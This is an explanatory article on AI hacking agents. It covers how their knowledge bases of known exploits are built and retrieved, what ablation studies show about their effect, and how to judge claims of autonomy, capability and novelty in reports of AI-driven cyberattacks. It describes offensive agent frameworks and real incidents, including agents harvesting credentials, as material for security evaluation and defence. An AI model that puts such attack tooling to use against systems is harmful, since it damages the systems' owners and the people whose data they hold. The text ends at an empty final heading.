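# Knowledge bases of known exploits in tests of AI attackers, and how to tell remembered techniques from new ones

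## Exploits, attacking agents and what a report of an autonomous attack claims

An AI attacker is a language model given hacking tools and a computer system to break into. Researchers run AI attackers against practice targets to find out how dangerous a model is, and criminals and state-backed groups now run them against real ones. Many include a knowledge base of attack information, such as known exploits and write-ups of past break-ins, that the model can consult. The model's training data also includes a good deal about hacking. When an AI attacker gets in, it may therefore have looked the method up, remembered it or worked it out. Knowing which of these happened helps predict how the system would do against a flaw nobody has written about.

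### A flaw and its history

Suppose a public library has a web application for booking meeting rooms, and a mistake in the login page sometimes lets a visitor in as somebody else without the right password. This common kind of mistake is a vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, defines a vulnerability broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A careless setting can therefore qualify as well as a bug.

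An exploit is a procedure or piece of code that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow, in this case signing in as the librarian. A proof of concept (PoC) is a minimal working exploit that shows the flaw is real. A researcher's PoC for the booking application might sign in to a dummy account on the researcher's own machine and stop there.

Once the flaw becomes public, it normally gets a CVE ID, an identifier that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *Terminology* marks "CVE" alone as ambiguous because people use it for the identifier, the record behind it, the list of records and the program itself. In accounts of attacks, it nearly always means the identifier. The record describes the flaw but does not give instructions for exploiting it.

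An agent can identify a known flaw and still fail to exploit it. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source attack systems and two baselines on the same challenges. Where the task was to exploit a flaw with a CVE ID, about 57% of the runs matched the target to the right CVE but then failed to build a working attack. One flaw can also have many exploits. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) set agents to work on a single flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter, and varied the defences and the goal. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios.

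Someone finds the library's flaw and reports it to the developer, who checks the report, decides how urgent it is and writes a patch. The developer then announces the flaw and the patch, but the flaw remains a danger until the library's staff install the patch on their own server. CERT/CC points out that the patch is often a step in the middle of the process. Before the announcement, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning it is not yet publicly known. Afterwards it is a one-day, meaning it has been disclosed but is still unpatched on the target. Some benchmarks use "zero-day setting" more loosely, for a disclosed flaw whose description the testers withhold. Someone who breaks into the library in June with an exploit published in May can do real damage without having discovered anything new.

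People who track exploits professionally still confuse an exploit's publication with its use in an attack. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) keep separate dates for a flaw's discovery, disclosure, first public exploit, first exploitation and patch, and never count a proof-of-concept exploit as exploitation. One of their data collectors had been recording the publication of exploits as attacks, an error that produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. In November 2026, fewer than 1% of the 418,263 CVE records in their database had any evidence of exploitation, though many attacks surely go unrecorded.

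### The attacking agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, read the result and act again. Its framework is the software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and any knowledge base. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what the loop changed in penetration tests, which are authorised, simulated attacks. PentestGPT, an early system, could reason about what to try next, but a person had to type the commands and carry the results back, whereas an agent runs the commands and reads the results itself.

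In one turn of the loop against the library, the model might request the login page, which the framework fetches and returns as text. The model then picks out a version number and chooses what to look at next. After enough turns, the history grows too long for the model to take in, so most of the frameworks Peng and colleagues reviewed combine planning and execution with some form of summarising.

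The agent works through several stages over many turns. It starts with reconnaissance, identifying the software the library runs. It then must find a flaw, either by matching the software's version to a published advisory or by probing the login page for misbehaviour that nobody has described. It exploits the flaw to get into the librarian's account, then uses that access to reach something else, such as the membership records on a neighbouring server.

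An agent can be good at each stage of an attack and still fail to complete it. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of credentials, sessions and routes between stages of an attack. End-to-end success was 31% on PentestEval, a 2025 benchmark that the reviewers cite. That figure is probably out of date, and better design has already made a large difference in one lab, where the research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 multi-machine environments and the strongest baseline did so in 3. The headline "AI hacks library" would be accurate whether an agent opened one account or copied the whole membership database.

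### Three claims in one sentence

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a break-in that was "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). Readers of such a sentence tend to conclude that people did very little (autonomy), that the attack worked (capability) and that the AI came up with something new (novelty). Hugging Face's sentence supports the first conclusion. The intrusion itself establishes the second, but only to the extent that it reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. The sentence contains no information about novelty.

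People argue most over the claim of autonomy. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) distinguishes automation, which carries out predefined steps, from autonomy, which adapts to situations the designers never programmed for. He grades systems from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (every security task, in all conditions, without human involvement) and places the best systems of 2025 at Levels 3 to 4. His main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report flaws. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them.

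The example shows less about autonomy than Mayoral-Vilches takes from it. The review came after the system had finished its attacks, and the company said it was done because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which a criminal would not have to satisfy. The review does affect the measure of capability, because once people can remove false findings, the final tally reflects the combined performance of the people and the system.

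*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) still placed current systems at Levels 3 to 4 in September 2026. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what the company's analysts believe is the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. The two reports can both be right, because Level 5 includes repairing the flaws and is therefore poorly suited to measuring attackers. People also prepared that attack, even if nobody steered it. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, a configuration file had instructions for the system's user on where to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation".

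To judge an attacker's capability, readers need to know how many attempts it made in total. If an account mentions only the successful ones, readers can't tell an attacker that usually succeeds from one that just tries many times. Otto reports that after vendors patched two flaws in the web language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, and most of them did not work.

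An attack can use a new flaw, a new exploit or a new combination of known steps. Google described a system, which its researchers named "exploit_agent", that watches widely used software for patches, compares the code before and after, infers the flaw from the change, then drafts an exploit and executes it. The vendor already knew about the flaw, but the exploit may well have been new. Google's description of fully automated "vulnerability discovery" is accurate only if working out a flaw from its patch counts as discovering it.

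One of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, as in each of these invented cases involving the booking application.

| What happened | Autonomy | Capability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent works all night with nobody watching, tries a published exploit on 100 libraries and gets into none | True | False | False |
| A person directs every step, has the model adapt the same published exploit and gets into 90 of the 100 | False | True | False |
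| A person and a model find a login flaw that nobody had reported, but their exploit works only on a test machine and fails at all 100 | False | False | True |

Real cases are messier, but the same distinctions apply. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an agent that an attacker had fitted with extra hacking skills. The agent acted with considerable autonomy, since the team recovered no instructions from the operator beyond the initial task, but it targeted an old flaw that already had a CVE ID.

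Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the reverse case, in which the company for the first time saw an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. People planned the attack, and Google may have stopped it before it began. The flaw was similar to the library's. SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* says it was in the two-factor login of a web-based administration tool. Google inferred AI involvement from the style of the script, which included an invented severity score. A script's style can help show who wrote the exploit, but not who found the flaw.

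Public tallies of AI-assisted attacks mostly record how autonomous the AI was. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger, listed 289 published reports of such attacks up to 17 November 2026. Its compilers judged that the AI ran on its own in 25, was semi-autonomous in 67 and assisted a human in 197. They also grade the evidence that AI took part, but neither grade covers whether the flaw was new. The compilers warn that they count reports rather than attacks.

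### Supplied and remembered knowledge

Suppose the agent gets into the booking application on its first attempt. Its knowledge base may have held a matching PoC. If it had no knowledge base, the model's training data may have included the developer's advisory. The flaw may also have been in neither place, and the agent worked it out. The library's server log could look identical in all three cases.

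Supplied knowledge is attack knowledge that reaches the model during the run, from a knowledge base, a hint, a tool, a web search or a person. Remembered knowledge is attack knowledge that the model learned in training. Peng and colleagues make much the same distinction between external knowledge and the model's "parameterized" knowledge, which training stores in the model's internal numbers. An experimenter can remove a knowledge base and run the test again, but can't remove remembered knowledge as easily.

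An agent's tools are an easily overlooked source of attack knowledge. The agent that Unit 42 examined could generate scans for Nuclei, a scanner that uses templates for known flaws, so some attack knowledge came with the software. Knowledge of the target is separate. In a white-box penetration test, the tester starts with the source code and design documents. In a black-box test, the tester starts with only what is visible from outside the system. The term "black-box" therefore describes what the agent knew about the target, and an agent in such a test may still have had many known exploits available.

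Attackers also supply their AI tools with known techniques. The Next Web reported that Chinese hackers had experimented with a plug-in for Anthropic's Claude that held a distilled knowledge base of vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes another case, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents there. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their troubleshooting without an operator, but preconfigured playbooks drove the scanning and harvesting.

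### Inflation depends on the claim

Inflation is the amount by which a report overstates what the system could do without the help it had. It has no size until somebody states the claim. Say that an agent with an exploit library gets into 60 of 100 copies of the booking application, and the same agent without the library gets into 15. Write *S*(*h*) for the success rate with help *h*. If a claim allows only the help *c*, then

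inflation = *S*(*h*) − *S*(*c*).

The same experiment can give different inflation depending on the claim made about it. For the claim "this AI can break into such sites unaided", *c* stands for no help, and the inflation is 60 − 15 = 45 percentage points. For the claim "an attacker equipped with this library can break into most such sites", *c* and *h* are the same, and the inflation is zero.

The remaining 15 need care because some of them may rest on remembered knowledge. They could still be called "unaided" in the ordinary sense, but remembered knowledge would be a serious objection to the claim that an agent "finds flaws that nobody has described". An exploit library can also lower results instead of inflating them. Peng and colleagues found that knowledge bases brought no gain in most cases, and that badly matched entries misdirected agents. The presence of an exploit library is therefore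 a reason to ask about inflation, not proof of it.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches the same position for benchmarks in general. It argues that interpreting a score starts with specifying the intended inference, because only then can anyone list the conditions under which it holds and look for evidence of them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that one result can support several limited conclusions without supporting a chain of inference built from them. For example, an attack report may soundly conclude that an agent ran alone and that it broke into its target, but it does not follow that the agent can break into any target alone.

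Real attackers have exploit libraries, so 60 is the relevant figure for the librarian deciding whether to install the patch tonight, and the unaided figure of 15 is only of academic interest to her. But 60 is close to useless for judging whether the agent could break into software with no published flaws, and even 15 may overstate its chances.

Anyone who reads that an AI autonomously attacked a company can put these questions to the account:

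- What attack knowledge did the system have, and how did it reach the model?
- How far does the success rate fall without it?
- Did somebody name the flaw, or did the agent have to find it?
- Could the model have remembered the flaw or the solution from training?
- What in the record of the run shows where this particular success came from?
- If every step was already known, was the combination a discovery?
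- What would the people who published the account have to disclose before an outsider could check any of this?

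## How a knowledge base of attacks is built and reaches the model

An agent's knowledge base is mostly text and code that people wrote for other people. It usually reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the collection for passages relevant to the current task and adds them to the model's prompt. The framework's builders choose the sources, prepare them for searching and decide who or what searches them. These choices affect how much of an attack the model has to work out itself, which can range from nearly all of it to almost none.

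### Sources

Peng and colleagues compared the sources behind 16 systems and grouped them by how specific they are. The most specific are collections of payloads, the inputs or code that carry out an exploit. Six of the 16 systems use HackTricks, a large public repository with instructions for attacking particular services. Three others search the web during the run, where the available material changes from day to day, so a later test may not reproduce what they found.

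A write-up explains how somebody solved a whole exercise, usually a capture the flag (CTF) challenge, in which finding a hidden string counts as success. Unlike a list of payloads, it shows how one step led to the next. It can also contain the answer to the test, so Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, kept CTF write-ups and walkthroughs of practice machines out of the knowledge base for their agent, PentestGPT v2. They included tool documentation, general attack playbooks and CVE descriptions indexed by software version. The model may still remember such write-ups from training.

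Peng and colleagues' remaining group is standard security knowledge, which includes MITRE ATT&CK, CWE and CVE records. ATT&CK catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use at each stage of an intrusion, CWE classifies software weaknesses, and each CVE record describes one flaw in one product. They argue that this material helps an agent reason about unfamiliar situations instead of replaying a known attack. That is plausible for ATT&CK and CWE, but a CVE record gives the agent a much bigger hint than a general description of how attackers steal passwords.

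The term "knowledge base" covers collections that differ in size and content. Cruiser, one of the open-source agents that Peng and colleagues tested, has three text files, which list 1,806 usernames, 5,393 passwords and 2,695 payloads for one type of web flaw. LuaN1aoAgent, another agent they tested, searches documentation on more than 60 categories of attack.

### Preparing the material

The simplest way to prepare long documents is to cut them into chunks. VulnBot splits security manuals into 750-word pieces, and an embedding model converts each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunking takes little effort, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a procedure from the sentence listing the versions it works on.

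Other builders rewrite the material first. CTFAgent uses a language model to reduce thousands of write-ups to entries with three fields: the scenario, the exploit method and an example payload. These entries have little room for the original author's false starts. They link a recognisable situation directly to a method, and recognising the situation is often the hard part of an attack.

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, went further and rewrote exploits so that an agent could run them without first getting someone else's code to work. They started with 228,139 CVE records from 2015 to 2025 and selected 31,332 flaws that might let an attacker run code on the target remotely. They searched GitHub for exploits of these flaws, then dropped any that needed a person to click through an interface or that attacked Windows services. That left 2,185 code repositories covering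 694 CVE IDs.

A language model read each repository and filled in a descriptor with more than ten fields, such as the programming language, the other software required, the parameters and the order of operations. The system used the descriptor to produce a short manual and, for exploits that were scripts, a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. More than a third of the scripts failed at this stage. The finished collection had 1,378 modules, and Mai and colleagues added another 1,077 exploits from Metasploit, a widely used framework of ready-made attacks.

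CHECKMATE, the system that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, has no text to search at all. Its builders turned Metasploit modules, scripts for the network scanner Nmap and templates for the flaw scanner Nuclei into actions, each with preconditions and effects. Preconditions are facts that must hold before the action makes sense, and effects are facts that hold afterwards. If *S* is the set of facts known so far, the planner can use action *a* when

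pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*, and afterwards *S* becomes *S* ∪ eff(*a*).

An action against the library's booking application might have the precondition "the target runs version 2.3" and the effect "the agent has a librarian's session". Exploits often fail, so CHECKMATE does not assume that the effect occurred. After each exploit attempt, a language model reads the output and adds only the facts the output supports. The planner, which is ordinary software, works out which actions are possible and fills in details such as the name of the Metasploit module. The model picks an action from the planner's list, carries it out and interprets the result.

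### Finding an entry

Most text collections need a search method, and the commonest is dense retrieval. As *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) explains, an embedding model maps the query and the stored passages into the same vector space, and the system ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the query vector **q** and the passage vector **d**:

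cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so two vectors that point the same way score 1 however long they are.

Suppose the developer of the booking application rewrote the login page for version 2.4, which removed the flaw in 2.3 and introduced a different one. The two versions need different exploits. Now imagine an embedding with only three numbers, standing for the product, the login flaw and the version. The agent's query about version 2.3 is (5, 5, 1). The correct entry is a terse note that barely mentions the login page, (5, 2, 1). The entry for version 2.4 has wording very close to the query's, (5, 5, −1). The scores are

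- version 2.3: 36 / (√51 × √30) ≈ 0.92
- version 2.4: 49 / (√51 × √51) ≈ 0.96

and the wrong exploit comes first. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them stands so neatly for the version. The arithmetic only illustrates how a difference in wording can outweigh the one character that matters.

Peng and colleagues describe this problem in penetration testing, and experiments in other fields support them. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models financial questions with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. The models picked the right answer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That task is harder than matching version numbers, because a question about stakes "over 15%" requires comparing numbers. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives a closer example from software documentation, where a question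 about version 2.0 returned the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 first. Many CVE descriptions are also near-duplicates, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which adds to the difficulty.

Exact matching avoids the confusion. PentestAgent uses the product and version it found during reconnaissance as a lookup key. The security system in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) keeps its embedding search but adds 1.0 to the score of any document that contains the CVE ID from the query. However, an exact lookup for "2.3" can miss an entry that reads "all versions before 2.4", or one that lists the product under an old name.

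Many frameworks therefore combine the two. The usual formula, which *VulTriage* (2026) uses to look up CWE entries, is a weighted average:

score = α × cosine similarity + (1 − α) × keyword score.

CyberStrikeAI, an open-source attack agent, sets α to 0.7. At that weight, the entry for version 2.3 returns to first place if its keyword score is only about 0.1 higher than the competing entry's.

Combining keyword and dense search can make results worse. *HackerSignal* (2026) tested search methods on 1,990 exploit and advisory texts, each matching one of 340,536 CVE descriptions. A hybrid search put the right description first 68% of the time. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.95 for advisories from GitHub but 0.29 for texts from ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits. A purely dense search scored 0.46 on the ExploitDB texts. Exploit code may share few words with the official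 description of the flaw, which would explain why keywords hurt there.

Even when the search finds the right subject, the top result may not work. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), a test on ordinary code, the best of 23 embedding models ranked a working solution first for only 33% of queries, but had one in its top ten for every query. Frameworks usually pass several entries to the model, which must then choose among them. This takes some skill, though far less than inventing the method.

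### Skills and tools

A skill is a stored procedure with a name and a short description. The model sees the descriptions and opens the full text only when it wants one, which saves space in the prompt. CyberStrikeAI has 22 of them. (ThreatBook has since discontinued its open-source version because attackers were using it, The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports, but independent copies remain available.)

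In this arrangement, the model has to suspect a particular kind of flaw, such as a database flaw, before it opens the skill for it. CHYing, another agent in Peng and colleagues' study, instead matches keywords in the exercise's hint to categories of flaw and loads the corresponding skills automatically, so whoever wrote the hint has done part of the diagnosis.

"Skill" can also mean something closer to a program. In PentestGPT v2, a skill chains several tools together and tries an alternative if the preferred one fails. This gives the model an expert's sequence of steps, including the fallbacks.

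A report might not count Nuclei templates, or even Metasploit modules, as a knowledge base, although the modules contain the exploits themselves. Peng and colleagues observe that choosing a template or module from its description and filling in its parameters is in effect retrieval. Yet they list the agent Tinyctfer as having "No knowledge base system", although it can use sqlmap, a program that detects and exploits database flaws. For H-Pentest, they list more than 50 documents as external knowledge but leave out the Nuclei scan that runs before the model makes its first plan. If an experimenter deleted those documents, the agent would still have Nuclei's library of known flaws, so it would be wrong to call it "unaided".

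An agent may not use a tool it has been given. Wang and colleagues found that the coding agent Claude Code often wrote its own web probes when thousands of Nuclei templates were available. Only a record of the run can show whether the agent used the templates or wrote its own probes.

### How much is left to the model

A general catalogue leaves the model the most to work out for itself. RefPentester, for example, retrieves tactics and techniques from ATT&CK, and then possible actions described in abstract terms. Such an entry might describe bypassing a login page, but the agent still has to find the flaw in the specific page it is attacking and write an exploit for it.

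A worked example leaves the model less to figure out. One of CTFAgent's entries might describe a similar mistake in a different application and include a payload that worked there. The model still has to recognize the similarity and adapt the method to the new target. If it succeeds, it has taken the technique from the write-up but worked out for itself that the technique applies.

When a PoC matches the target, somebody else has already solved the central problem. The model still has to pick the right PoC and adapt it to the target, and frameworks differ in how much adaptation they leave to the model. PentestAgent gives the model the details of an exploit script and instructs it to reason through them before acting. Mai and colleagues' modules come with a manual and a working environment, so the model often only has to choose a module and supply the target's details.

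In the most automated setup, the framework runs the proof-of-concept exploit itself. CTFSOLVER has templates for serious flaws in Apache servers, two WordPress plugins and MitmProxy, and by default it runs all of them on the pages it probes. If a template matches, an agent goes on to collect the flag, and the model does not have to identify the software or look for a flaw. The model devises its own attacks only when no template matches.

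An entry's place in this order depends on the target, so a whole system has no fixed place in it. A PoC for the booking application is a matching PoC when the library runs version 2.3. The same file is a worked example when the target is a rival product with a similar mistake, and a distraction when the flaw is unrelated. A reader who learns only that an agent "used a RAG knowledge base" therefore can't tell how much help it had.

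### One run from scan to break-in

An agent attacking the library might have a knowledge base of proof-of-concept exploits for both versions of the booking application and search it using dense retrieval alone.

| Step | What happens | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Scan output | A scanner reports the booking application, version 2.3 | The scanner's built-in rules for recognising software |
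| Query | The model searches for login flaws in version 2.3 | The model, which decided to try the login page |
| Retrieved entries | The search returns the PoC for 2.4 first and the PoC for 2.3 second | The people who wrote and collected the PoCs |
| Choice | The model compares the version numbers and rejects the first PoC | The model |
| **Method** | **The second PoC shows which mistake in the login check to use, and how** | **The researcher who wrote the PoC** |
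| Action | The model changes the address and account name, runs the PoC and gets the librarian's session | The model, for the changes |

The row in bold shows how to get past the login check, which was the decisive idea in this run. The scan did not reveal it, and the model did not have to discover it. The model still did useful work, and a weaker one might have stopped after trying the exploit for version 2.4. If the search had returned only CWE's general description of faulty login checks, the model would have had to find the mistake in this application itself. The decisive idea would then have been its own, unless it remembered the flaw from training.

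## How much a knowledge base changes measured success

The most direct way to find out what a knowledge base contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. Two groups ran ablations in 2026 and got results that seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues found that four of six frameworks scored higher without their knowledge bases. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a knowledge base helped every framework they tested and raised one framework's exploitation rate from 66% to 90%. Whether the knowledge base already held an exploit for the target probably explains much of the conflict.

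### Six frameworks without their knowledge bases

Peng and colleagues used 22 web challenges from a public set made by the company behind XBOW. The challenges are original, so an agent usually faces a familiar type of flaw in an unfamiliar program. Every framework ran on the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, and attempted each challenge twice. Each captured flag was worth 2 points on an Easy challenge, 3 on a Medium one and 5 on a Hard one. There were nine Easy, nine Medium and four Hard challenges, so the maximum score over both attempts was 130.

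The last two columns show how many of each framework's 44 attempts succeeded, calculated from Peng and colleagues' breakdown of the scores by difficulty.

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Successes with (of 44) | Successes without (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
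| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |

Most of the differences look much smaller when counted in successes. H-Pentest lost one success on an Easy challenge and gained one on a Medium challenge, for a net change of one point. LuaN1aoAgent's seven-point difference comes from one Easy flag and one Hard flag. Apart from Cruiser, no framework changed by more than two successes.

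A difference of two successes could easily be chance. Suppose a framework has an even chance of solving each of five challenges and always or never solves the rest. Those five account for ten attempts, and the number of successes among them has a standard deviation of √(10 × ½ × ½) ≈ 1.6. The difference between two such experiments has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a gap of two would be common even if the knowledge base were unchanged.

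The experiment therefore suggests that these knowledge bases helped little on these challenges. The evidence that they did harm is much weaker and comes mainly from Cruiser. The scores of two ordinary coding agents also suggest that the knowledge bases helped little. Peng and colleagues gave these agents a terminal, a short prompt and no knowledge base, and they scored 72 and 69, more than Cruiser, CyberStrikeAI or H-Pentest scored with their knowledge bases. XBow-Competition, which runs on the same software as the agent that scored 72, scored 71 without its knowledge base.

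### What the agents did with the entries

The agents' logs contain few knowledge base searches, which may explain the small effects. LuaN1aoAgent completed searches in only 22 of its 44 attempts, usually one in each of those 22, and searches made up at most 1.8% of its tool calls in any attempt. Cruiser completed searches in nine attempts. Peng and colleagues conclude that models do not naturally use a knowledge base unless the prompt and the tool descriptions push them to. When an agent never ran a search, the contents of the entries are unlikely to explain its success or failure.

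When agents did search, the results often misled them. The clearest case is Cruiser, which relied so heavily on the password patterns in its stored word lists that it failed to get past simple login pages. Without the lists, it found the right username and password through its own testing. Twelve of the 15 points it gained came from Easy challenges.

Other agents lost time to unhelpful advice but still captured the flag. On one Easy challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition both retrieved advice about forging login tokens, although the solution lay in the data submitted through a form. XBow-Competition spent a long time trying to forge tokens. Both agents eventually dropped the idea, and each captured the flag in both attempts.

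An entry on the right subject can also mislead if it is incomplete. One Hard challenge contained an obscure variant of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The agent found entries on cross-site scripting, but none covered the variant. When the listed methods failed, the model gradually moved away from the correct answer and toward other kinds of flaw. In another challenge, XBow-Competition retrieved two kinds of relevant advice but tested only one.

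### The challenge with a published flaw

One stored exploit accounts for the whole difference between CTFSOLVER's scores of 88 with its knowledge base and 84 without it. Challenge 026 contained a real, published flaw in the Apache web server, and the knowledge base held a PoC for it. CTFSOLVER runs its stored PoCs automatically, so the model did not have to search for this one. CTFSOLVER captured the flag in both attempts with the knowledge base and in neither without it, and those two flags are worth four points.

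Peng and colleagues also compared all 15 of their systems on this challenge, in 30 attempts. In five, the agent learned the Apache version but never connected it to the flaw. In 17, the 57% mentioned earlier, the agent named the right CVE ID but could not exploit it. It typically read files on the server and never tried to go further. The other eight attempts succeeded, two by CTFSOLVER and six by systems that each succeeded once and failed once.

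Peng and colleagues attribute those six successes to luck in composing the payload. One of the six successes was by XBow-Competition, which failed this challenge without its knowledge base. Two of the six points that its knowledge base appears to add therefore probably came from a lucky attempt.

### Tests on copies of published flaws

Yu and colleagues built their whole test from flaws like the one in challenge 026. They took 70 web targets from Vulhub and Vulfocus, two public collections of deliberately vulnerable systems. Their knowledge base consisted of PoC templates they had verified, and they ran each agent with and without it.

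They measured two abilities separately. The first, which they call targeted vulnerability recall, is the share of targets on which the agent named the correct CVE ID:

identification rate = *N*(detected) / *N*(total).

The other, the functional success rate, is the share on which it produced the expected damage, such as gaining remote control of the server:

exploitation rate = *N*(exploited) / *N*(entering the exploitation phase).

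If an agent failed to identify the flaw, the test paused and added the correct identifier to the prompt, which Yu and colleagues call ground-truth injection. This prevents a failure in reconnaissance from hiding an agent's skill at exploitation. But every target then enters the exploitation phase, so the exploitation rate includes attacks the agent could not have completed alone.

Two frameworks faced all 70 targets, each with two models.

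| Framework and model | Identified with knowledge base | Identified without | Exploited with knowledge base | Exploited without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61 (87.1%) | 38 (54.3%) | 57 (81.4%) | 43 (61.4%) |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 56 (80.0%) | 33 (47.1%) | 54 (77.1%) | 38 (54.3%) |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 59 (84.3%) | 43 (61.4%) | 54 (77.1%) | 39 (55.7%) |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 61 (87.1%) | 32 (45.7%) | 45 (64.3%) | 31 (44.3%) |

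Exploitation rises by 14 to 16 targets in every row. Yu and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each target, but four gains of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues then tested five frameworks with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 of the targets. The knowledge base raised Hexstrike-AI's identification rate from 54% to 90% and its exploitation rate from 66% to 90%. With the knowledge base, all five frameworks had identification rates between 84% and 90%, but they differed much more in how well they used it, with exploitation rates from 62% to 90%. NeuroSploit's exploitation rate rose the least, from 54% to 62%. The researchers attribute this to its rigid attack plans and output checks, which leave it little room to alter a payload.

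Even the 66% includes break-ins that needed help. Without the knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI identified 27 of the 50 flaws and exploited 33, so at least six of its successes needed the injected identifier. The five frameworks together exploited 142 of 250 targets in that condition. Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases without the knowledge base in which an agent missed a flaw and then exploited it after being told. If all 51 belong to this part of the study, as their place in the results suggests, the agents identified and exploited 91 targets (36%) on their own.

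Yu and colleagues never state how many of the targets had a matching template. The overlap was probably large, because they prepared the standardised background knowledge along with the 70 targets and acknowledge that the results show the models' dependence on earlier exploit templates. A large overlap would also explain why identification improved so much. If nearly every target had a template, a model could name the flaw by matching the scanner's report to an entry on a fairly short list.

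### Coverage

The share of a test's targets for which the knowledge base holds a matching entry is its coverage, *c*. Write S_match for the success rate on the covered targets and S_other for the rate on the rest. The overall success rate is then

S = c · S_match + (1 − c) · S_other.

Suppose a hypothetical agent breaks into 80% of the targets its knowledge base covers and 30% of the others. On a test where the knowledge base covers 60% of targets, the agent scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The same agent with the same knowledge base scores 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35% on a test where only 10% of targets are covered.

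Coverage can even decide whether the knowledge base seems to help or harm. Suppose this agent gets into 35% of targets of either kind when it has no knowledge base. Near matches mislead it on uncovered targets, which is why its rate there drops from 35% to 30%. An ablation at 60% coverage would find that the knowledge base adds 25 points. At 10% it would find no effect, and at zero it would find a loss of five points. If S₀ is the success rate without the knowledge base, the effect changes sign where

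c = (S₀ − S_other) / (S_match − S_other),

which here is 5 / 50, or 10%.

CTFSOLVER's results fit this pattern. Only one of the 22 challenges is described as containing a published flaw with a CVE ID, so its stored PoCs covered about 5% of the challenges. On that challenge, CTFSOLVER succeeded in both attempts with the knowledge base and in neither without it. On the other 21, it succeeded in 32 of 42 attempts either way. The knowledge base therefore raised the total only from 32 to 34 successes in 44 attempts.

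CyberStrikeAI did slightly worse with a knowledge base in one study and much better with one in the other. Peng and colleagues recorded 23 successes in 44 attempts with its own knowledge base and 25 without. Yu and colleagues, using Gemini 3 Pro, recorded 54 exploited targets out of 70 with their knowledge base and 39 without. The two knowledge bases differed. CyberStrikeAI's own collection mixes payloads with general security knowledge, while Yu and colleagues supplied verified templates. The tasks also differed. Peng and colleagues used original challenges, which rarely have an exact match in any collection, while Yu and colleagues used copies of published flaws, which often do. Yu and colleagues also gave the agent the correct identifier whenever it failed to find one, which makes the right template much easier to look up.

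The models also differed, so coverage alone may not explain the change of sign. The knowledge base in Yu and colleagues' study helped both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but neither group ran CyberStrikeAI with the other's model. A cleaner experiment would keep the framework, model and targets fixed and delete only the entries that match those targets. The resulting drop in success would measure the value of the matching entries, and any remaining difference from an agent with no knowledge base would measure the value of the other entries.

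### Exploits packed into tools

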